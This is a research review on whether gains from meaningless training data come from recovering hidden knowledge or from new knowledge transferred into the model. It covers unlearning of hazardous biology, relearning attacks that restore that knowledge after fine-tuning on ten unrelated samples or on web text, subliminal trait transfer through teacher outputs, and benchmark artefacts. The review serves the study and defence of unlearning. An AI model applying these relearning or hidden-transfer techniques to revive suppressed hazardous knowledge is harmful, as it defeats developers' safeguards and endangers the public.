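# Recovering Hidden Knowledge or Transferring New Knowledge: What Meaningless Training Data Does to a Language Model

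## Two explanations for a gain from meaningless training data

Developers normally improve a language model by training it on examples of what they want, but a model's test score sometimes rises after training on material with no visible connection to the test. Researchers have reported this in at least three settings. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that models had supposedly lost. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with random rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on another model's answers to everyday instructions became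 better at counting letters, although none of the answers involved that skill.

A gain from meaningless training data has two basic explanations. The model may already have had the knowledge or skill in a form its ordinary answers did not show, and the extra training made it usable. Or the data, however empty it looks, may have added something the model lacked. The test score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

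### How a model gains and loses knowledge

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. An alternative that takes fewer computing resources keeps the original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how the model can change but still leaves plenty of room for a new fact, so the use of an adapter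 does not show that fine-tuning only uncovered knowledge the model already had.

One of the two main ways to keep a model from knowing something is data filtering, which removes documents on the unwanted subject before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology relevant to weapons. They flagged documents with a keyword list, used a trained classifier to check some of the flagged documents again, and pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the documents that remained.

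Unlearning acts later, on a finished model. It needs a forget set (say, text on enhanced pandemic pathogens) and a retain set (general biology), and further training pushes performance down on the forget set while holding it up on the retain set. One simple method, among several that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested, minimises

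Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain),

where α sets the weight of the retain set. This formula penalises good predictions on the forget set, and a model can satisfy it either by losing the knowledge or by failing to use it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, accordingly separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it, and notes that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. The contrast with filtering matters a great deal for what follows. An unlearned model once learned the hazardous text. A filtered model never saw it, apart from whatever slipped past the filter.

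Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of examples to copy. In the version with checked answers, the model writes several responses to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the correct one. This requires no worked solutions. An update then makes the responses with higher rewards more probable. In the random-reward experiments, rewards are assigned by chance instead of by the checking program.

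In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model. The student may see only sampled tokens, meaning the words the teacher happened to produce, or it may see soft labels, the teacher's probabilities over the possible next tokens. Suppose a teacher listing animals gives "cat" a 60% chance and "owl" a 2% chance. A sampled token will rarely reveal anything about owls, while the soft label shows the 2% outright, and shows it every time. A temperature setting τ controls how much of this detail survives. The teacher turns a raw score z for each option k into a probability

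p(k) = exp(z(k)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

with the sum running over all options j. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, explain that a low τ gives something close to a plain label, while a high τ keeps more information about the teacher.

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on outputs unrelated to that trait. In the original demonstration, summarised by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

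### Recovery, strengthening, transfer and test artefacts

Latent knowledge is information or skill that a model's weights hold but its ordinary answers do not show. Recovery is a gain that comes from making this knowledge usable again. Transfer is a gain in knowledge or skill that the student model lacked and acquired through the training signal.

Many cases fall between these two explanations. If the student already had a weak form of an ability, and signals from a teacher that is better at it caused the gain, the gain is best called strengthening. Letter counting is an example, since the student in *Beyond Owls* got some counts right before any training. Such gains are hard to interpret. The model may have applied a sound procedure unreliably, or it may have lacked part of the procedure, and a rise from poor to middling accuracy is consistent with both. To get a cleaner case of transfer,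 *Beyond Owls* had to use an invented task that no pretrained model could have met, which was to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights.

The remaining possibility is that the gain is a test artefact, a rise in score that reflects answer format, guessing tricks or memorised test items rather than knowledge. Such rises are easy to produce. WMDP-Bio, the usual proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, is a four-choice test on which blind guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but scores often rose. Properly falsified documents cannot teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the text's biological style helped the models exploit regularities in the test.

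Format can mislead in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls*, one student trained on sampled tokens learned to answer every question in the random-network task with four whole numbers, which the original model did on 0.1% of questions. The student's answers were no better than giving the average answer to every question, but a test that gave credit for well-formed answers would have shown a large gain.

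Two issues complicate results on mathematics tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reward checking in reinforcement learning, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind the best-known random-reward result, can reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 test from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It seems very likely that much of the test was in the Qwen model's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's message, makes the Qwen base models perform markedly worse, so the starting score may understate what the model could do. Training that only accustoms the model to the template would then look like progress in mathematics.

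### Information in the weights and information the model can use

Language models commonly hold knowledge that they do not show, at least when that knowledge is factual. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, with more than half of its gradable responses correct on at least one of two such tasks. A fact counted as known only if the model passed the same threshold on all four plain questions about it, which varied the wording and ran in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk). The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Reasoning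 recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

This is good evidence that a model can answer a question wrongly even when it encodes the fact. The encoding test is better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent, because a model that fails the test may still encode the fact in a form that neither prompt elicited, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

Skills complicate the distinction between recovered and new knowledge, because the weights do not have to store the answer to a mathematics problem as a separate fact. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If the problem X determines the answer Y, then H(Y | X) = 0, meaning that no uncertainty about Y remains once X is given. In that sense, the question already contains all the information, but a weak model lacks the computation to extract it. They borrow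 a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a limited family of predictors can use. Training can increase this usable information without changing the total.

A gain in arithmetic and a gain in recalling dates raise different questions. If a date was never in the weights, it has to come from outside, but a model might, in principle, form an arithmetic procedure from parts it already has, without outside information about any answer.

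What a model "already has" can be defined more precisely by what it can produce before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so bare possibility is too weak a standard. They instead consider what the model can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and search, which they call its accessible support. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They argue that we can't tell which happened just from knowing whether the method was imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitating a stronger model's solutions may bring in something new, and reinforcement learning may only make behaviour that was already accessible more frequent.

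For reinforcement learning that penalises distance from the starting model, the ideal end point shows why:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability of response y to prompt x, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward rescales the probabilities that the starting model already assigns. If every response has the same expected reward, as when a coin toss decides it, the reward factor cancels against Z and q equals p₀. Under this idealised formula, random rewards should change nothing on average, so the gains that Shao and colleagues observed must come from features of real training that the formula leaves out.

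Accessible support is a useful idea, but it depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, and Li and Liu do not offer a unique way to measure it. A solution that appears once in a thousand attempts is accessible for some purposes but not others.

### Could the data have come out differently?

A more basic question for any case is whether the training data could have come out differently if the knowledge had been different.

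The question is a version of a test that Deeb and Roger apply to weights. They take a fact that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. By their definition, unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. Formally, this means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Likewise, if a set of training examples would have been the same whichever answer was true, a model cannot learn the answer from them.

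Coin-toss rewards pass this test by construction. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is an independent random draw, replacing the answer key with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. This holds only if nobody uses the answer key for any other training decision. If a researcher runs the experiment many times and keeps the version that scores best, the result depends on the answer key again.

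Wikipedia text does not depend on what any teacher model knows, which rules out a teacher as a source of new knowledge. The text may still depend on the facts themselves, since an article on the World Health Organization would read differently if the organisation were a year younger. This matters only if the passages used for training bear on the questions the model is asked. Łucki and colleagues therefore chose data with very low mutual information with the unlearned material, including general Wikipedia documents with minimal overlap.

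Training data can also be "unrelated" in the sense that it does not resemble the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how forgotten content returns after fine-tuning on harmless data, and finds that text with similar sentence structure pushes an unlearned model's weights in much the same direction as the forgotten text would. Similar syntax does not indicate whether an event happened in 1948 or 1949, but it can affect how readily the model recovers a stored answer. "Meaningless" datasets may therefore differ a good deal in how strongly they trigger recovery.

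A teacher's outputs, by contrast, depend on its weights, which depend on what it learned. This is true even of outputs about other subjects, so a teacher that had learned something else might have produced slightly different lists of numbers. Searching the lists for forbidden topics would not show whether they differed.

### One secret bit

A small example shows what follows. Let a fair coin decide a secret bit B, either 0 or 1, and let us ask a student model to name it after training. This student has had no contact with B, and its starting weights would be the same whichever way the coin fell. Somebody who has not seen the coin writes the training text. The student's final weights depend on its starting weights, the text and the random ordering of the training examples. None of these depends on B, so the student's guess G cannot depend on it either, and

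P(G = B) = ½ · P(G = 0) + ½ · P(G = 1) = ½.

It makes no difference how much text there is or how clever the training method is. The student stays at 50%. (On a single bit it will simply be right or wrong, so a real experiment needs many independent secrets to tell 50% from anything higher.)

A student whose weights did record B, but which answers at random because of unlearning, could climb from 50% to 100% after training on the same text. The text only has to disturb whatever kept the model from using the bit, not supply it, and that may take very little. One reason, according to Donoway and colleagues, is that when a pretrained model has only a few possible ways of handling a task, one or a handful of examples may be enough to select the right one. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show which is wanted without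 teaching any arithmetic.

Now suppose that a teacher that knows B writes the text. Learning the bit may have slightly shifted its other habits, so that 51% of the numbers it writes are odd if B is 1, and 49% if B is 0. One such number carries only about 0.0003 bits of information about B. But with ten thousand numbers, an observer who knows about the shift can check whether odd or even numbers are more common and identify the bit correctly about 98% of the time. With soft labels, the observer would need only one, because it shows the 51% or 49% directly.

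The 50% ceiling therefore no longer applies, but the student may still not beat it. The student is trained to imitate number lists, not to find B, so it gains only if the adjustments that make its numbers more like the teacher's also happen to improve its answer about the bit. Dependence on the knowledge is necessary for transfer but not sufficient. A gain would not prove transfer either, because a student with latent knowledge of its own could recover it while training on the teacher's text.

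Behrens and Zdeborová built something close to this example in real networks. Their teacher memorised random labels, each one of three classes, for a set of points on a plane. Because the labels were random, no point's label could be worked out from the others. A student then trained on 60% of the points and was tested on the other 40%. It scored about 30%, roughly chance level, when trained on plain labels, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same points. The additional information about the unseen points can only have come from the teacher, so its soft labels for one set of points carried some of what it had memorised about another. In some of their other settings, the student recovered the held-out labels perfectly. This is a milder case than the owls, since the student trained on the same kind of task that it was tested on.

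### What depends on the answer

A filtered model is supposed to be safe because it never learned the hazardous knowledge. *DETER* (2026) notes that when a developer publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model directly on the missing subject, so filtering can only make relearning harder. Filtering should protect better against training on unrelated data. If gains from meaningless data are always recovery, a model that never held the hazardous knowledge has nothing to recover, and a company can adapt it to its own documents without bringing the knowledge back. If transfer also happens, training on the outputs of an unfiltered teacher could give the model that knowledge, and a search of the training data for hazardous topics would miss it. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power,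 whereas an ability that must be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. A developer who mistakes transfer for recovery will trust the filter too much. The opposite mistake may lead a developer to blame the new training data for knowledge the model already had.

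## Testing whether unlearned knowledge was removed or hidden

To test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, researchers can train the model a little further on text that does not contain the missing answers, then question it again. If it now answers correctly, the knowledge was still in its weights. If it still cannot answer, that does not prove the knowledge was removed, because the extra training may have failed to recover it.

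Łucki and colleagues ran the founding experiment on Zephyr-7B, an open model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before any unlearning. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with an ordinary safety training method, DPO. RMU, then the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, pushes the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) towards a random pattern when it reads hazardous text. NPO makes the correct answers to hazardous questions less probable. DPO trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer, and researchers already knew that such training tends to hide knowledge.

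RMU lowered the score to 29.9%, NPO to 29.5% and DPO to 27.9%, all close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on ten samples from the retain set, which by definition does not overlap with the tested knowledge. The RMU model's score rose to 61.6%, the DPO model's to 57.0% and the NPO model's to 52.7%. With 1,000 samples, all three models fully recovered the accuracy they had lost. Fine-tuning on ten samples lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, by less than two points.

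The RMU model gained about 400 correct answers out of 1,273. Ten samples of other material could hardly teach it 400 specialised facts, so recovery is by far the most likely explanation. Part of the gain may still be a test artefact, because a model whose activations turn random on hazardous text also can't use guessing tricks, such as always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues measured 46% accuracy for that trick, so regaining it could explain a rise to 46%, but not to 61.6%.

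The ten samples restored about 92% of the points lost to RMU, 80% of those lost to DPO and 66% of those lost to NPO. So RMU, which is meant to remove knowledge, was easier to reverse than DPO, which only teaches refusal. Łucki and colleagues see NPO's slower recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning, but NPO also did more general damage than RMU (MMLU was 52.1% after NPO, 57.1% after RMU and 58.1% for the original model), and 1,000 samples still undid its unlearning.

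General biology is still somewhat related to hazardous biology. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) used less closely related text, training unlearned models on OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. They tested RMU and LLMU, a method that worsens the model's predictions on the forget set while keeping its other predictions close to the original's. The table gives the models' WMDP-Bio scores.

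| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |

Every model returned to within a point of its original score or slightly above it. The result was much the same when the researchers had tried to make the models unlearn all of biology. Scores on general biology questions were originally 65% and 70%, fell to 7–14% after unlearning, and then rose to 60–71%.

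The unlearned models could score below 25% because they often gave no answer. The Llama model with LLMU got only 3.0% of all questions right but 59.4% of those it answered, so it answered about one question in twenty. The Zephyr model with LLMU was right on 68.9% of the questions it answered, slightly better than the original model. So for LLMU, much of the fall in accuracy and much of the later rise came from changes in how often the model answered, though the questions it still answered may have been easier. The RMU models were right on only 39.1% and 29.6% of the questions they answered. Their accuracy on answered questions later recovered too, which answering more often can't by itself explain. Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by counting whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

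### Forgotten pictures that come back

It is hard to say exactly what unlearning should have removed from a language model, because the model can infer some facts about pathogens from general biology. Retraining the model without the hazardous text would show what it would still know, but few people can afford to do this with a large model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the effect in small image classifiers, which avoid both problems.

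Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a forget set of 500 aeroplanes. They chose atypical aeroplanes, which a network tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. A network classifies typical pictures almost perfectly even without training on them, so there would be almost nothing to recover.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forget set fell to around 50%, close to that of a network retrained from scratch without those pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks on the retained pictures alone, and for several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes jumped to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so training on the retained pictures does not by itself improve accuracy on the missing ones. The difference was even clearer when the forget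 set contained atypical pictures from all ten classes, where many unlearned networks again reached nearly 100% while the retrained network's accuracy remained very low. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger network and on other picture collections.

They also replaced the retained pictures with ones the network had never been trained on, and the recovery became somewhat weaker. Data from the original training may therefore restore forgotten knowledge better than new data of the same kind, even when neither contains the forgotten items. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for language models, since classifying a picture is not much like recalling a fact about a virus. But the experiment shows that ordinary unlearning can leave nearly all of the targeted knowledge in place even when the network matches a retrained one on the usual accuracy test.

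### Why ordinary training brings the knowledge back

Two unlearned models can give the same answers but respond differently to training on unrelated text. Suppose a model answers correctly when k − s is above 1, where k is the support from stored knowledge and s is the effect of whatever suppresses it. The original model has k = 4 and s = 0. An unlearning method can bring k − s down to zero by erasing the knowledge (k = 0) or by adding suppression (s = 4), and the resulting models give the same answers. Now suppose that training on unrelated text cuts any suppression to a quarter. The suppressed model then has k − s = 4 − 1 = 3, so it answers correctly again. The erased model has no suppression to reduce, so its k − s stays at zero.

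Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for added suppression inside models that had unlearned facts about celebrities. For each neuron, they computed

A = h · ∂P(y | x)/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activation and P(y | x) is the probability of the forgotten answer y to question x. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it holds the answer down. Real erasure should shrink the positive values. Under most of the methods they tried, the larger change was growth in the negative ones, while the neurons that supported the answer kept much of their influence. The formula only estimates each neuron's effect from a small change in its activation, but this evidence does not depend on retraining the model, and it points to the same conclusion.

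It is less obvious why training on unrelated text should weaken the suppression. One reason is that training on ordinary text does nothing to reinforce it. Suppression can also worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, and further training that repairs this damage may undo the suppression too. Doshi and Stickland measured such damage as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. On web text, the Zephyr model's perplexity rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 after LLMU. After RMU it rose only to 8.5, yet the hazardous knowledge still came back, so the repair of obvious damage can't be the whole explanation.

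Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general one. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, but a few directions account for most of the variation from one piece of text to another. Unlearning mainly changes the activations along these dominant directions. Many different texts share them, so later training easily pushes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that later training reverses along direction k is about

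1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the amount of later training and c is a constant. If a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one, then by the time training has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only about 2% along the minor one. In the researchers' experiments on Llama 3.1, later training often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions. The derivation assumes that the later text shares its dominant directions with the forgotten text. This is reasonable for other facts on the same subject, which is what they trained on, and less certain for arbitrary text.

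The image experiments suggest that distance matters too. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each unlearning method had moved the weights from their original values, and the methods that moved them least were generally the ones whose effects vanished most easily. They also tested networks with weights part of the way between the original and unlearned versions,

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θᵤ,

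for values of α from 0 to 1. With easily reversed methods, the networks in between worked well. Between the original network and the one retrained from scratch, accuracy collapsed along the way. An easily reversed method seems to leave the model a short, smooth step from where it began, and ordinary training can take it back.

A correlation across a dozen methods would be fairly weak evidence for this on its own, but the researchers also built methods that deliberately push the weights far away. Two of these, one that adds random noise to the weights and one that rewards distance directly, resisted recovery much better. However, they reduced accuracy on new pictures, and accuracy was lowest for the most resistant methods.

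### Which unrelated text works best

If later training recovers knowledge by weakening its suppression, some texts should do this better than others. Researchers disagree about what makes a text effective. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, that sorts later training text by how closely its subject matches the unlearned subject. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the closest text describes the character, loosely related text concerns wizards and magic, and the unrelated text is Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that printers use as filler.

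They scored each answer by ROUGE-L recall, the share of words in the original model's answer that reappear in the same order. The table shows their results for models unlearned by gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly.

| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | Closest text | Loosely related text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
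| Hazardous science (WMDP) | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning recovers more when the training text is closer in subject to the unlearned material. They also report that relearning raised the ROUGE-L score in every case, but their figures show that in the test on famous people, filler lowered it for all three unlearning methods they tested. Small gains are hard to interpret because ROUGE-L measures shared wording, not correctness. After gradient ascent on the WMDP material, the model's answers were full of nonsense symbols, so any training that restored fluent English would raise the score a little without recovering any facts.

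*Rethinking Benign Relearning* challenges the ranking by subject. Hu and colleagues scored each model after one pass through its text, so the longer texts in BLUR gave the model more updates. A single measurement can also miss the peak, because recovery rises and falls during training. The paper repeats the comparison with the same number of training steps for every text and reports the best score reached during training. Under these conditions, the closest text lost most of its advantage. Filler worked about as well as either of the other texts in the Harry Potter benchmark, but not in the other two benchmarks.

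The Harry Potter comparison has another flaw. The text about the character gives his date of birth, and the benchmark asks for his birthday. At least some of what looked like strong recovery from a closely related subject may therefore be the model learning the answer from the text.

In place of subject, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* credits sentence form. The researchers measure it by counting the single-character edits that turn one string into another:

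similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string.

"Cat" and "cut" differ by one edit out of three characters, so their similarity is 0.67. In the Harry Potter benchmark, filler scores 0.182 on this measure, between the closest text (0.189) and the loosely related text (0.177), which is consistent with their similar effects. But these gaps are tiny, and counting character edits between English and mock Latin is a very rough way to measure syntax.

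The better evidence comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which used a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious writers and then unlearned the ones about ten of those writers. The test questions gave details such as a writer's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. One set of later training examples had the same subject as the test but a different form, with questions about the ten writers' birthplaces, genres and awards. The other set had the same form and asked for the full names of different writers. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.2349 for the same-subject examples and 0.4513 for the same-form examples.

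Examples in the same form brought back more names than examples on the same subject under all three unlearning methods. In one comparison under gradient ascent, the examples on the same subject restored no names, while those in the same form restored names after only a few updates. With SCRUB, a method that drives the model's output on the forget set away from the original's, the examples in the same form restored all the forgotten names. The examples on the same subject did surprisingly badly, given that they repeat the names being tested. Neither set produced any correct names in a model that had never learned about the ten writers.

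The researchers' explanation is that unlearning suppresses the stock phrases in an answer more than the names. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", the opening phrase recurs across many examples, so the unlearning updates for that phrase all push in the same direction. The name appears in far fewer examples. The ratio of the model's average prediction error on the stock phrases to its error on the names rose steadily during unlearning. Later training on questions in the same form makes the stock phrases probable again, and the model then produces the names too.

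Questions about invented authors are unusually similar in form, which probably makes form look more important than it would be elsewhere. Two follow-up experiments used knowledge from pretraining. In one, trivia about other fictional worlds (Frodo's birthday, Gandalf's signature spell) restored a model's answers about Harry Potter, sometimes to the original level or above. Passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although they wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions. In the other, the model had forgotten a passage about enzymes. Text that copied the passage's sentence structure but replaced the facts with nonsense restored far more than text that copied the structure of the test questions. This counts against a test artefact, because text structured like the questions should have helped most if the recovery came from practice with their format.

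Form seems to predict these gains better than subject does where researchers have compared the two directly. But similar form does not appear to be necessary, since the web pages that Doshi and Stickland used restored nearly everything despite having little in common with the forgotten material in form or subject. Similar text may just remove the suppression faster. The disagreement has little bearing on whether these gains are recovery, because similar text supplies a missing answer only if it states one, as the Harry Potter passages did.

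### Unlearning methods that resist recovery

If unlearning fails because it adds suppression, a method that prevents suppression should make unlearning last longer. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2025 by penalising any growth in the negative influence of neurons as models unlearned facts about celebrities. They then trained the models on general instructions unrelated to those celebrities. Accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 0% to about 13% in both a Llama and a Qwen model, compared with 14–33% in Llama and 18–64% in Qwen for other methods. The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because the researchers treat 33% as the score for random answers. A model could therefore rise well above 0% without recovering anything if its wrong answers became random. Only two of the results, both for Qwen, exceed 33%.

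*Rethinking Benign Relearning* emphasizes form, and its remedy is to vary the form of the forget set. Before unlearning, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in that set in many ways, so that the suppression would not fall mostly on a stock phrase. This reduced the similarity between the forget set and the later training questions in the same form from 0.4513 to 0.2241. With enough unlearning, training on those later questions brought back no names. The model also scored higher on the authors it was supposed to remember, averaging 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning with the original questions. But the later training questions matched the old phrasing and not the new variants, so this test shows resistance to one kind of text that used to work, and other kinds might still bring the names back.

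A method can also do very well when it is tested only with questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model to decline questions about the Challenger disaster, and the model then revealed none of 25 target facts under direct, reversed or indirect questioning. These questions are a demanding test of the model's answers, but they don't show whether its weights still contain the facts. DPO also teaches refusal, and ten samples were enough to undo most of its effect in the experiment by Łucki and colleagues.

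The unlearning method most resistant to retraining so far comes from Xiao and colleagues, who direct unlearning away from the dominant directions and towards the minor ones. They retrained each unlearned model on part of the forgotten material and measured its accuracy on the rest, which they had chosen to share as little information with the first part as possible. On WMDP-Bio, where the original model scored 64.0%, retraining raised an RMU model from 26.7% to 49.8%, but raised their best version only from 22.8% to 26.4%, barely above guessing. Their best version scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model, so it avoided the heavy loss of general ability that other resistant methods have caused.

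Most of this resistance comes from an earlier technique, CIR, which removes the dominant directions from each unlearning update. With the same base method alone, the score rose from 29.9% to 58.8%. With CIR added, it rose only from 22.1% to 29.7%. The new technique made almost no difference without CIR, as the score still rose from 29.1% to 57.5%. The result also depends on how many directions the method excludes. When it excluded only two, the score climbed back to 36.7%.

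Xiao and colleagues retrained on forgotten facts rather than the kind of unrelated text that undid RMU and LLMU. Training on forgotten facts is probably the harder test because it stays close to the missing knowledge, but the results on sentence form are a reason not to assume that closeness of subject determines which test is harder. A score that stays near 25% could result from removal or from suppression along directions that later training rarely changes.

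## Controls that rule out reteaching

A model that quickly relearns something after unlearning may have had it all along, or it may be learning it afresh. Speed alone doesn't show which, because nobody knows how fast an otherwise identical model without the knowledge would learn. Researchers have often relied on speed anyway. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of epochs (full passes through the forgotten data) a model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on that data. It treats a short relearn time as a sign that information remains. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tried a version of this measure, but models unlearned with most methods recovered within one epoch, so the measure could not rank the methods. Slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, because some methods deliberately make fine-tuning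 slower, as Deeb and Roger point out.

Relearn time is also flawed because the model trains on the same facts that the test asks about. Unrelated text, such as the web pages that Doshi and Stickland used, mostly avoids this problem, but a large collection of web pages may still state some of the answers. Researchers have developed two stricter controls. In the first, they train the model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others, chosen so that the training data cannot reveal the tested answers. In the second, they give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

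### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger randomly divide the facts to be unlearned into two sets, T and V. They make the model unlearn both sets, train it on T with the correct answers, and then test it on V. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model then answers questions about V correctly, the answers must already have been in its weights. Training on T should also recover V better than training on unrelated text does, because the same unlearning suppressed both sets, and training that weakens the suppression of T should weaken it for V too.

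The test is a practical substitute for their definition of removal, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, under which the unlearned weights carry no information about the correct answer. Measuring this directly would mean training many models on data in which the answer varied, with the World Health Organization founded in 1948 for some models and in 1949 for others. Accuracy on V is much easier to measure, and it puts a minimum on the information. Suppose that the four options of each question are equally likely beforehand. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, an accuracy of p then implies an average of at least

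2 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/3)

bits per question. This is zero at 25% and about half a bit at 64%, out of the two bits needed to answer correctly every time. There is no matching maximum, because the retraining may fail to reach what the weights contain.

For this reason, Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning method by how it does against the most successful attack:

U* = argmin over U of [max over attacks of E(accuracy on V after the attack)].

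The attacker has the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and E is the average over random splits. Retraining on T is only one possible attack, so it gives a lower limit on what a determined attacker could recover.

### Datasets and the recovery rate

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Years contains questions about when major events of the 20th century happened. For MMLU, the general-knowledge test, they grouped the subjects into ten categories with little shared content and used four for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set. WMDP-Deduped contains questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Many of the original 3,260 questions relied on the same piece of information, so they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill, which left 785.

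The fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years. No pretrained model could know these pairings, so the researchers first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. For every dataset, they used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

They summarise each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

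Because the original model also trains on T, any benefit from practising the question format should raise both numbers.

Xiao and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on Years. The original model scored 68.4%, RMU lowered this to 33.0%, and training on T raised it to 64.3%. The recovery rate is about 64.3 / 68.4 = 94%. This is approximate because 68.4% is the original model's accuracy without further training.

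RMU's recovery rate of 94% is close to complete, but a model that only guesses would score 25% and so have a recovery rate of 25 / 68.4 = 37%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers RMU's rate only slightly, to 39.3 / 43.4 = 91%. The correction matters much more for the most resistant method that Xiao and colleagues tested, which scored 30.9% after retraining and whose recovery rate falls from 45% to 14%.

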